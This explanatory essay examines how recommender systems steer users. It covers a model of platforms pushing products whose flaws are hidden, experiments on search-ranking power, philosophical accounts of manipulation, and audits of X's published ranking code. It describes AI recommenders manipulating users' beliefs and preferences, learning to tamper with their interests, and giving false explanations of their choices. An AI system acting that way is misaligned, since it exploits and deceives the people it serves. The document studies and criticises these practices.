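The platform has several products, each either good or poor. At any moment it offers the user one of them at a price it chooses. A good product never produces bad news. A poor one eventually does, and the first piece of bad news reveals that it is poor. Some poor products start out "glossy", meaning that something such as an attractive appearance or a delayed cost hides their flaws. A glossy product produces no bad news until the gloss wears off at a random time.

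The user begins with some belief $\mu$, the probability that the product is good. While she keeps using it and no bad news arrives, her belief rises at the rate

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \mu(1-\mu)(1-\lambda)\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is how often a poor product without gloss produces bad news, and $\lambda$ is the probability that a poor product is still glossy. Her belief changes fastest when she is most unsure. She knows that gloss exists and allows for it, so her belief changes slowly when gloss could easily explain the lack of complaints.

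The platform knows which products are glossy because it has watched similar customers, but the user doesn't. Only poor products are glossy in the model, so the platform also knows that these products are poor. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the user doesn't realise the platform knows this, so she infers nothing from what it offers her.

A good product is worth 1 to the user at each moment and a poor one is worth 0, so she will pay at most $\mu$, which is what the platform charges. Without its extra knowledge, the platform would offer whichever product she thought best until bad news arrived, then the next best. She would break even on average, because the price would match a correct estimate of the product's worth. With the extra knowledge, the platform can steer her towards or away from glossy products.

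Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the platform's knowledge makes users better off if a product's misleading initial appeal fades quickly enough, and worse off if it lasts long enough. The platform's profits rise in both cases.

### Gloss that lasts a week or a year

A simplified version shows why duration matters. Suppose the platform has two products and cares about its total income over the next 52 weeks. The user thinks each product has a 50% chance of being good, and half of all poor products are glossy. Without gloss, the user recognizes a poor product after one week of use. The platform then offers the other product, and if both fail, the user stops buying.

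The platform knows that one product is glossy and the other is plain. The plain one is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, because being plain rules out the possibility that it is both poor and glossy.

The user pays 0.5 in the first week for either product. After a week without bad news, she can rule out a plain poor product, so she pays 2/3. If gloss lasts only a week, a second week without bad news proves the product is good, and she pays 1. If gloss lasts a year, she keeps paying 2/3.

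| Expected total over 52 weeks | Gloss lasts a week | Gloss lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's income, plain product first | 34.67 | 34.44 |
| Platform's income, glossy product first | 34.11 | 34.50 |
| User's net benefit, plain product first | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| User's net benefit, glossy product first | −0.78 | −34.50 |

When gloss lasts a week, the platform does better by starting with the plain product, because the glossy one would soon fail and delay the sale of something that may be good. When gloss lasts a year, the platform starts with the glossy product, because it can't disappoint anyone within the year, while the plain one has a one in three chance of failing after the first week.

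Starting with the year-long gloss gains the platform only 0.06 but leaves the user almost 35 worse off. Even a slight concern for its reputation could change the platform's choice, and so could a longer horizon. If the platform counted income over two years, it would expect 69.3 from starting with the plain product and 57.9 from starting with the glossy one. A long-horizon recommender could therefore be better for this user than a short-horizon one, although in the ten-round example planning ahead made changing the user profitable.

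The third result is that adding products makes the user worse off if gloss lasts long enough, the products look about equally good to her at first, and the platform already has enough of them. In the example, each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten.

The user's tastes never change in this model. She wants good products, but her beliefs lead her to pay for a poor one. It is a separate question whether steering her this way is manipulation in the ordinary sense, as the paper's title implies.

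### Would users see it coming?

The harm depends on users not suspecting the platform's offers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a fully rational user could treat any offer other than the product she thinks best as a sign of manipulation. The platform could then not use its extra knowledge. Her suspicion would protect her from gloss that lasts a year, but she would also lose the platform's help when gloss lasts a week.

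Real users are probably somewhere in between. The surveys suggest that most know an algorithm is choosing for them, but a general suspicion isn't enough to know which product to avoid. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether people would learn to recognize the steering over time. Their paper offers a theory and no measurements, so they call for empirical work on how common steering is.

The main results still hold if the platform makes some errors about which products are glossy, or if it can also estimate their true quality. The pricing assumption is harder to apply to a free feed, which can't charge more as users grow more confident. For the model to apply there, watch time would have to take the place of payment, with users watching more of what they believe is good.

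The model has only one platform, so it can't show whether competition would help. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) suggests that it could. In one of its models, two firms offer interchangeable services and each user picks whichever is better for them. In equilibrium, neither firm can change users' behaviour at all without losing money.

But users can leave for a better service only if they can tell which one is better. In the example where the gloss lasts a year, an honest rival that started everyone on plain products would disappoint a third of its customers after the first week, while the platform selling glossy products would disappoint none for a year. Early reviews would favour the worse service, and competition might even push the honest rival to copy it.

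### Measuring the power to steer

Performative power is how much a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Hardt and colleagues define it as

$$P = \sup_{f} \; \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\big(z(u),\, z_f(u)\big)\right]$$

Here $z(u)$ is what user $u$ does now, $z_f(u)$ is what that user would do under algorithm $f$, and "dist" is the size of the difference between the two. The formula averages this difference over all users $U$ and takes the largest average any available algorithm could produce. Suppose three people watch 2, 5 and 0 hours of true crime a week, and would watch 3, 5 and 2 hours under another ranking. The changes are 1, 0 and 2 hours, so the average is 1. If no other ranking would change their viewing more on average, the firm's performative power over true-crime viewing is one hour a week.

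The measure counts welcome changes as much as harmful ones. An investigator needs to know only what would happen if the algorithm changed, and doesn't have to know the firm's motives or define its market.

Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra accuracy a firm can get from steering people is at most a fixed multiple of its performative power. A firm with little performative power can therefore gain little accuracy by steering people rather than fitting the behaviour it already observes.

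Knowledge about individuals increases this power. In the paper's analysis of how people adapt to a firm's decisions, a single rule for everyone moves some people a long way and others hardly at all. A firm that can tailor its rule to each person can push everyone as far as they are willing to go. Good alternatives reduce the firm's power, because people will accept being pushed only as far as the service is worth more to them than their next best option.

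### Swapping search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power for web search, starting from an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping comparison service, partly by moving rival services down the search results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

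The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each search, it randomly left the page alone or made one of several changes, such as swapping two results or hiding the advertisements. From September 2023 to January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, and 45,625 of those clicks were usable. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

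Google's first result normally got 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16% when it was swapped with the third. On pages where Google showed a shopping box, the researchers estimated that moving the first result down one place and adding the box and advertisements together reduced that result's clicks by 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Relevance still mattered, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did. In early tests, users gave no sign of noticing the changes.

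Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimated how such changes could affect a shopping comparison site. Suppose 80% of the visitors who reach the site through links come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. If moving the site down reduces its clicks by 66% when it was first and by somewhat less when it was second, say 53% on average, then Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic from links. The inputs are partly assumptions, but the calculation shows how an investigator could use an experiment on clicks to estimate a company's power over another business.

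The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for the public. They also deliberately kept the changes small, partly because the Commission's own experiment on Bing had to stop after a week when results got too bad. A search company could make much larger changes, so the results are better read as a minimum.

The experiment's results concern clicks and don't show that tastes changed, since people with stable preferences may still click the top link to save effort or because they trust Google's ranking. A feed might influence its users more, since they arrive without a query and may not know what they are looking for, but the experiment didn't test one.

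### The case for a platform that knows more

A recommender is useful mainly because it has information its users lack. The MovieLens experiment suggests that recommendations inform people about films they are unsure of, which the site can do only because it has other people's ratings. In the glossiness model, the platform's knowledge also protects users from products whose flaws would soon show.

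Even the power to persuade can work in consumers' favour. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models a monopolist whose customers value a product at anything from 0 to 1. Without advertising, the monopolist charges 0.5. If targeted advertising can raise each person's valuation by a chosen amount at some cost, a campaign designed for profit increases the price to about 0.82. A campaign designed for consumers lowers it to about 0.27 by creating enough extra demand at the low price to make that price worth charging. Consumers gain overall, but some lose because they buy a product they would not originally have thought worth the money.

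In the glossiness model, users lose when the platform profits from their mistakes and they are slow to discover them, so the information gap is not itself the harm. Making platforms share what they know, for instance by showing how customers rated a product after a year, might be a better remedy than preventing them from learning it.

In the example with year-long gloss, the platform would earn more by truthfully telling the user which product was plain. She would pay 2/3 for that product in the first week and 1 from then on if no bad news came. The platform's expected income would be 34.67, against 34.50 from starting with the glossy product, and the user would break even instead of losing 34.50. But if she believed whatever the platform told her, it could call the glossy product plain and earn 51.67. Disclosure would therefore protect her only if someone outside the company could check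 it.

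## When does influence on preferences count as manipulation?

A platform that calls a glossy product plain is lying, and lies are easy to condemn. Most recommendations involve no statement at all. The system puts one item above another, and because any order influences somebody, an account of manipulation has to explain which influence is wrong. Four invented cases help to test the main accounts:

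- A bookseller sees that a customer buys only crime novels. He hands her a historical novel and explains why he thinks she would like it, and within a year she reads both.
- A listener asks a music service to get him into jazz. The service mixes a few jazz tracks with the soul he already plays, and adds more as he stops skipping them.
- A lonely woman watches sad videos to the end, so her feed shows her more of them.
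- A recommender that maximises watch time over many months makes its users more partisan, although no engineer meant it to.

### Four accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's ability to decide, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but in both cases the person knows what is happening. Manipulation typically also targets particular individuals and exploits a weakness in how people decide, but strictly, the influence only has to be intentionally hidden.

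Susser and colleagues apply their definition to Uber. They call it manipulative that the company showed drivers maps mixing current demand with predicted demand, which misled them about where they would earn more. They are less troubled by Uber lining up the next ride before the current one ends, because drivers can see what the app is doing. By the same reasoning, a video app that automatically plays the next clip would not count as manipulation.

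*‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) builds on the idea of a nudge, a way of arranging options that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any of them or much affecting their costs. A cafeteria that puts the salad in front of the lasagne is nudging its customers. A hypernudge is a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating. A speed hump slows every driver, including ambulance drivers, whereas Google Maps works out a new route as soon as a driver ignores its advice. A feed similarly adjusts to what each user does and to trends among all users. Yeung objects that many nudges work by bypassing deliberation, which she regards as a form of deception, and that hypernudges do so through algorithms nobody outside the company can inspect.

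In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) defines manipulation by the manipulator's carelessness. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. On this view, an app's notification is manipulative if its designers would have sent it even if it gave users no reason to open the app. Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, since parents often have to influence small children who can't yet follow reasons.

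Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four criteria that a definition might use, without settling on one definition.

| Criterion | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people would raise the system's reward in training | The system may never act on the incentive |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it plans how its influence will serve its objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
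| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | It is unclear how much they would need to know |
| Harm | People would have been better off without the influence | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

A system can have intent in this sense without being conscious. One of the tests Carroll and colleagues discuss is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. A similar test checks whether a recommender shows polarising items because they change users.

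### The four cases

The table applies each account to the invented cases.

| | Susser and colleagues | Yeung | Klenk | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookseller | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation if he wants her to see the book's merits | Not covert or harmful |
| Jazz | Not hidden | A hypernudge, but he asked for it | Depends on why the service chose its method | Incentive and intent, but not covert or harmful |
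| Sad videos | Manipulation only if the company means to hide what it is doing | Probably deceptive without her specific consent | Manipulation if the company wants her to watch and ignores her reasons | Incentive, probably covert; intent and harm uncertain |
| Partisan users | Not manipulation without intent | Unclear, because nobody chose the direction | Careless about their viewing, but nobody aimed at their politics | Intent only if the system learned to plan the change |

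The accounts agree about the bookseller because he is open and gives reasons. But suppose he would give any pitch that sold the book, whether or not it told the customer anything about the story. Klenk would then call him manipulative, while Susser and colleagues would not if the customer could tell it was a sales pitch. Klenk accepts that his definition covers much of ordinary selling, which makes it less useful for identifying what is wrong with a feed.

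Recommending the sad videos resembles a practice described in a Facebook document that leaked in 2017. According to the Australian newspaper that obtained it, advertisers could target teenagers when they felt worthless or insecure. Susser and colleagues consider such targeting manipulative "beyond any doubt", though Facebook denied offering it. But in the invented case, nobody has to identify the woman as lonely. The system may recommend the videos only because people with her viewing history finish them. She may also find them comforting, in which case showing her more is not obviously harmful.

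For the partisan users, the accounts differ over whether a machine's planning can substitute for a person's intention. Carroll and colleagues allow that it can, so a recommender that learned the three-phase strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would meet the criterion of intent. A feedback loop that changed users by accident, as in Nadia's case, would not.

Writing in 2021, Klenk also suggested that machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most machines cannot grasp what a reason is. A ranker that outputs only click probabilities still cannot, but a language model can now explain why someone might enjoy a record. It is harder to establish whether the system recommended the record for that reason.

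### Does the influence have to be hidden?

Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the hidden-influence account. Klenk describes a father who tells his daughter that he and his wife will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She knows what he is doing and cancels the trip anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) adds nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss.

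Susser and colleagues reply that the target of an open guilt trip either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and gives in for bad reasons. This reply works less well for another of Klenk's examples, in which Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still comes away from the site resenting the left, though nobody has forced her to feel that way and she hasn't decided to.

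The hidden-influence account also implies that an attempt at manipulation is not manipulation if the target sees through it. Klenk objects that this makes the wrong depend on how alert the victim is, and that it encourages governments to educate users instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues partly avoid the problem by judging practices by what a company tries to do, not by whether it succeeds. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) takes a middle position, treating covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

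Even if it matters whether influence is hidden, most users already know that an algorithm selects their feed, and it is unclear what else they would need to know. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar problem about graphic warnings on cigarette packets, asking whether a government must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because people can reasonably assume why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden, however, if the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings to get smokers to drink instead.

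By that standard, a platform could keep its ranking weights secret and still count as open, as long as users roughly understood why they see what they see. A user who assumes that her feed shows posts she is likely to enjoy would be wrong if the system chose posts to change what she enjoys.

### The argument from autonomy

Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own choices. They give the example of friends who know that someone wants to drink less and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where that person will see them. The plan works and serves the person's own goal, but the friends have still interfered with the decision. Applied to recommender systems, the argument runs:

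1. People choose autonomously when they can deliberate competently and endorse their reasons as their own.
2. Hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making prevents this, because nobody can weigh an influence they don't know about.
3. Some recommender systems influence their users in this way.
4. Those systems therefore undermine their users' autonomy.

Under premise 1, people only need to be able to give a rough account of their reasons if someone asks; they don't have to reflect on every choice.

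Premise 2 is more controversial, because Susser and colleagues apply it even when the person would have made the same choice anyway. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. People plausibly feel this way about careers and votes. Fewer will care who chose the order of ten short clips. Susser and colleagues also suggest that political choices need more protection than purchases.

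Premise 3 is an empirical claim. The search experiment suggests that a change in ranking can influence people without their noticing, but unnoticed influence doesn't prove that anyone exploited a weakness. Susser and colleagues would look at whether a company tried to conceal its influence, exploit vulnerabilities and target individuals. Internal documents could show whether it did, unless the system had learned the strategy by itself.

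One objection to premise 3 is that no one intends the effect. An engineer who sets a target for watch time may not have thought about users' politics. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues in response that intent can come from the designers, the user or the product's purpose, and that foreseeable effects may be enough, as they are in negligence. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need only pursue an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it.

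Baron's standard would cover a company that pursued watch time after its tests showed that the ranking made lonely users lonelier, but it would not cover a change that nobody could have foreseen. Susser and colleagues also doubt that accidental influences undermine people's sense of authorship, since everyone expects to be unaware of some causes of their behaviour. The objection therefore succeeds against this argument when changes are truly accidental, although such changes may still be harmful.

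Yeung rejects another objection, that users consent, because agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived, which requires specific consent. A cafeteria could get that consent by posting a sign saying that it displays healthy food prominently so that customers will choose it. If a feed favoured certain election candidates, its notice would have to say that it was designed to make users favour them too, so that people who objected could leave. Saying that the algorithm serves the company's commercial success would not be enough.

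In practice, few people would read it. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. Users also can't agree in advance to effects that the company hasn't foreseen. The jazz listener's consent is much better than a click on terms of service, because he chose the change himself and can tell whether it is happening. Carroll and colleagues similarly hold that influence is persuasion, not manipulation, if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it.

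The last objection is that parents, friends, schools and shop windows all shape what people want, so a recommender has no uninfluenced preferences to corrupt. Susser and colleagues agree that nobody is free of influence, but they see people as part-authors of their lives and hold that autonomy requires self-government rather than isolation. They also distinguish general social pressures from a system that uses information about one person to exploit that person's weaknesses for an identifiable company's benefit.

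The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares unavoidable influence to passengers bumping into one another on a crowded subway train. Some bumping is inevitable, but that doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse deliberate exploitation. The analogy doesn't help investigators measure the effect of a particular feed, which requires something to compare the feed with.

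### Compared with a random feed

A user's preferences before joining a platform are a poor standard for judging manipulation, because people change anyway, often for the better. A news feed that keeps a user informed will change her views. For this reason, one penalty for unsafe preference shifts added a second baseline, the preferences users would develop if recommendations were random.

Carroll and colleagues point out that this choice contains a value judgement. If random recommendations would make users more polarised, there is no obvious reason to treat that result as acceptable. The comparison could instead be with a chronological feed, a competitor's system or no platform at all, and each might give a different answer. A random feed would also reflect any effect that engagement ranking has had on what creators post.

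*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* objects that a random baseline cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Suppose a platform could measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the jazz listener likes jazz and how much the lonely woman likes sad videos.

| Liking for | At the start | After a random feed | After the recommender | What the user wants it to be |
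|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Sad videos | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The recommender has raised both figures by 0.3 compared with the random feed, so a rule that penalised departures from that baseline would treat the two cases alike. But the recommender has left the listener closer to where he wants to be (0.1 away instead of 0.4) and the woman further from where she wants to be (0.4 away instead of 0.1).

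### What users want to want

The last column of the table contains meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A guilty pleasure is something a person likes but would prefer not to like. Someone can also dislike exercise and wish they enjoyed it. Some meta-preferences concern the future. *Solutions to preference manipulation* gives the example of a co-author who dislikes mushrooms but would like to come to enjoy them. People also care how their preferences change, and may be happy to acquire a taste by exploring but not because a company engineered it.

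This standard handles the jazz and sad-video cases better than a random feed does, but clicks and watch time don't reveal the information needed to apply it. A person who loves sad videos and a person who wishes she could stop watching them may finish the same ones. Even an instruction to show fewer sad videos is ambiguous, because she may want to stop liking them, or she may like them as much as ever and just have an early start tomorrow.

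A platform would have to ask its users, and Carroll and colleagues suggest questions such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and whether they approve of a change after it has happened. *Solutions to preference manipulation* proposes showing users what the system has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and asking whether they agree. Instagram's list of inferred topics comes close to this by letting users say what they want to see, but it doesn't ask how they want to change.

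The paper also proposes asking for consent before a recommendation changes someone's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The platform would have to predict the change, and the evidence so far suggests that companies can rarely measure such changes even after they happen. Companies also have a financial reason not to ask, since many people might say they want to spend less time on the app. Some users might also want changes that a platform shouldn't help with, such as becoming more hostile to a minority.

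Meta-preferences can change too. Suppose the lonely woman's feed adds videos that present sadness as a sign of depth. After a year she is glad to be someone who loves sad films, and says so when the platform asks. The recommender now passes the test because it has changed her meta-preferences as well as her taste in films. *Solutions to preference manipulation* acknowledges this problem and leaves open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. They are probably more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, whereas a serious illness might change both.

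The platform could record her answer before she uses the feed, which would give it a standard it hadn't yet influenced. But holding her to that answer for years would deny her the right to change her mind, and she might have come to value sad films through her own reflection. It would help to compare her with similar people whom the platform had randomly assigned to a different feed. If both groups became equally happy to be sad-film lovers, the recommender probably wasn't responsible. If only her group did, that group's approval would be weak evidence that the change was welcome, because the feed would have helped produce that approval.

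## Why is it hard to find out what a recommender system does?

Comparing similar people on different feeds could reveal what a recommender does to them, but public debate is more often about whether companies should let outsiders see their algorithms. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) gives three reasons why algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people can't read code, and machine learning produces models that don't work the way people reason. Burrell's example of the third is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a loop or a crossbar, but what the network does is harder to describe, and someone who can read every number inside it may still be unable to explain its answer.

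Publishing the code can end secrecy, and experts can read it for everyone else, but neither makes a trained model easier to understand. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people can see inside a system and still not understand it well enough to hold anyone responsible for it. An algorithmic system also includes its users and the institutions that run it, so Ananny and Crawford want investigators to look across the whole system as well as inside the code.

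### What X has published

X is the only major social network that has opened parts of its ranking system, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In March 2023 Musk promised that readers of the code would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The company substantially updated that code in September 2025, then published a separate, rewritten version in January 2026 and expanded that version in May and August.

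| | March 2023 | September 2025 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on predicted responses | Published separately | All set to 0.0 in the code | Withheld | Published |
| Source code | Partial | Partial | Partial, rewritten | 10 to 15 times larger, still partial |
| Trained ranking model | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Small demonstration model |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Synthetic data only |

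The figure for the size of the August release comes from a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The omissions listed in *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, include the live model's learned numbers, the advertising auction, and the instructions given to the language model that classifies posts.

### What the weights reveal

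Weights show which responses a company has decided to reward. In 2023 Twitter gave a retweet a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 13.5, which was 27 times the weight of a like. By August 2026 a reply had only ten times the weight of a like. Twitter published the 2023 weights separately from the code because, as Narayanan explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute, engineers change the weights much more often than the code. X left the weights out of the January 2026 release "for security reasons".

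The fall in a reply's weight from 27 likes to 10 doesn't show that posts that start arguments now reach fewer people, because reach also depends on the probabilities that the model predicts, and X has replaced the model since 2023. The weights are also easy to misread. Engadget reported that a reply in 2023 was worth 27 retweets, but by these weights it was worth 13.5. The article also quoted a researcher who said the old system counted a post's actual likes and shares, but both versions multiply the weights by predicted probabilities.

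Researchers can use published ranking weights to test alternatives. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt Twitter's 2023 ranking in a simulation calibrated on tweets about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between tweets linking to unreliable sites and tweets linking to reliable ones, and sometimes widened it. A different rule, which held a tweet back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes, narrowed the gap without reducing engagement.

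Li and Gao explain that because the ordinary score is a sum, a high chance of likes can offset a low chance of replies. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies were 33% of the responses to unreliable sources and 46% of the responses to reliable ones. Li and Gao treat replying as a sign of thought, but Bier's remark that predicted replies did the most to promote ragebait suggests that many replies are not thoughtful. The rule might therefore work less well on real users.

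### Following one reply through the code

Source code shows how a system's parts fit together, but not necessarily what they do in practice. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code X released in September 2025. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to what produced it, ignoring code that the running system never reaches. They found 13 dead ends, where the code depended on something X had not released.

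One of their examples is a reply written by a paying subscriber and scored for someone who doesn't follow the author. The published code drops posts more than 48 hours old. By default, it also multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 0.5625 of the original score. But X can override both factors. The release also omits the model behind the original score and the real values of the weights combined with it, so an auditor who knows the default reduction still can't calculate the final score.

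The audit also found that by September 2025, the multipliers that favoured paying subscribers in 2023 were gone or remained only in code that no longer ran. The subscriber's blue checkmark had become one of the ranking model's inputs. The checkmark may now raise or lower a post's score. To find out which, Bekavac and Mayer would need to score matched posts with and without it, which requires the trained model.

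Some of the released code doesn't affect anyone's feed. The September release included 36 references to settings that no longer existed, all in old files that the current feed does not use. If the auditors hadn't checked which code was still in use, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned. They also found that X's language model, Grok, can label each post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for statistics, and nothing in the release uses it for ranking. But the system can log how many left-wing and right-wing posts each viewer receives, and it is impossible to tell from the code whether X uses those logs elsewhere.

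A similar ambiguity arose in 2023, when Twitter quickly deleted code that measured how often Twitter served tweets from specific groups of users (CSMaP, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, 2023). Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, later said that earlier versions had directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republicans. If he meant the deleted code, he overstated what it showed, because counting a group's tweets doesn't promote them.

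Reading the code can still correct some mistakes about how a system works. By one account, X's July 2026 change to reduce ragebait multiplied the reply weight by 15 for friends' posts. JOPR found that the August code instead adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, making the weight four times as large. The bonus applies only to original posts by people who follow each other.

These findings concern the released code, and outsiders can't confirm that X runs the same version. Releases also go out of date. In 2023 Musk said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the public copy received only two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he promised a new release every four weeks, but the next update in X's own notes is dated 15 May.

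### What the model and the data would add

Researchers with access to the trained model could give it a viewer's history and a post, and see which responses it predicts. They could then change one detail and see how the prediction changes. X's design makes this easier because the model scores each post without considering the other candidates, so those posts can't be the reason a score changed. Since May 2026 outsiders have been able to run a small two-layer demonstration model, but its predictions may not match those of the live system.

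Wiedemann objected to the January release, saying that any bias now lies in the trained model and not in readable code. He expects a model that learns from engagement to favour emotional and insulting posts, because they attract reactions. That is plausible and fits the Twitter audit in which ranked tweets were angrier, but the January code couldn't confirm it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that as neural networks make more of the decisions, even X's own engineers are less able to see how those decisions are made.

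Narayanan thinks the training data matter even more than the code. Two algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because an algorithm learns the patterns in people's behaviour from the data. Even a complete set of logs would lack users' responses to posts they never saw.

X could fill some of that gap with experiments. In the August code, JOPR found a mechanism that assigns every pairing of a post and a viewer to one of 100 fixed groups, so that X can withhold a chosen percentage of those pairings, set to zero by default. Anyone can read how the mechanism works, but they would need its results to learn how people respond when posts are missing.

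### Finding readable features inside a recommender

A sparse autoencoder is a method for finding readable features inside a neural network. While it processes a user's history, the network represents the user as a long list of numbers, $h$, and a single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the list from a few patterns drawn from a large collection:

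$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a pattern, and $f_i$ is its strength for this user. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers then look for what users with a high strength for one pattern have in common. If those users have all been watching horror films, the researchers might label the pattern "horror". They can test the label by raising the strength and checking whether the system recommends more horror.

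In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025), Klenitskiy, Polev and colleagues applied the method to a transformer that predicts a user's next choice. The patterns they found were easier to interpret than the network's original numbers and more often corresponded to a single concept. Strengthening or weakening a pattern also changed the recommendations, so the method might eventually give users finer control over what is recommended to them.

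However, the rebuilt list only approximates the original, and whatever it leaves out remains unexplained. People also choose the patterns' labels, and one they call "horror" might respond partly to films released in October. The experiments used research models, so they don't show how well the method would work on a ranker as large as X's.

### Reasons given to users

Most people will never read a recommender system's code, so some platforms offer short explanations of individual recommendations. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024), Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou used automated accounts, whose activity they knew exactly, to check the reasons TikTok gives under "Why this video". Many reasons were generic, and some referred to actions the account had never taken.

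The reason a platform gives for a recommendation can be true and still explain little. "You watched similar videos" fits almost any recommendation in a personalised feed. A more useful explanation would identify what would have changed the result, such as "without the two cake videos you finished on Tuesday, this would have ranked 40th". The company could check such a statement by rerunning the ranker without those videos in the history.

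X is testing its newest tool, which lets people who post on the site download a file listing any labels that might have limited the visibility of their account or posts over the past month. Slashdot reports that users must have posted at least ten times in that month, and Social Media Today adds that the test covers a random group of accounts at least a year old. Keith Coleman of X suggested that users give a chatbot the source code and their own account data and ask what affects their reach. The chatbot could explain the published rules, but like a human reader, it would have to guess at the live model's predictions.

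Neither kind of explanation covers how a feed affects someone over time. A user could receive an accurate reason for each of 10,000 recommendations and still not know whether the feed had changed her tastes.

### Why a readable model would not be enough

Suppose researchers had a platform's entire model and understood it perfectly. They would find a strong "topic A" feature that responds to recent clicks for Nadia, who clicked topic A more often as she saw more of it, and much the same feature for Tom, who had liked the topic all along. The model would be roughly right about both. It wouldn't contain the tastes Nadia would have developed on another feed, because predicting her next click doesn't require them.

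The recommender system's effect on Nadia's preferences depends on how she reacts to months of recommendations, so nobody can determine it by examining the model alone. Similarly, a chemist can know a drug's complete chemical structure and still need a trial to learn how it affects patients.

Interpretability could, however, help show what a system has learned to optimize. A long-horizon recommender might contain a feature that tracks how much an item will change the user's interests. If removing that feature changed the ranking, researchers would have good evidence of user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense. They would still have to check whether real users changed as the model predicted. They might find no such feature in a myopic recommender, even if it had changed its users by accident.

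Researchers could in principle calculate how a recommender system changes people from a readable model and a good theory of how people change. But existing theories disagree even about whether people move towards content they dislike or away from it, and choosing between them requires experiments on people.

### What outsiders can test

Most outside audits study what a system shows, using automated accounts, scraped pages or data from volunteers. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one, a study of news apps, inspected source code. Audits of outputs can establish that a skew exists. One found that new accounts on X saw a right-leaning feed during the 2024 US presidential election. Source code can help investigators work out whether such a skew comes from the pool of posts considered for ranking, the ranking weights or the treatment of paying subscribers.

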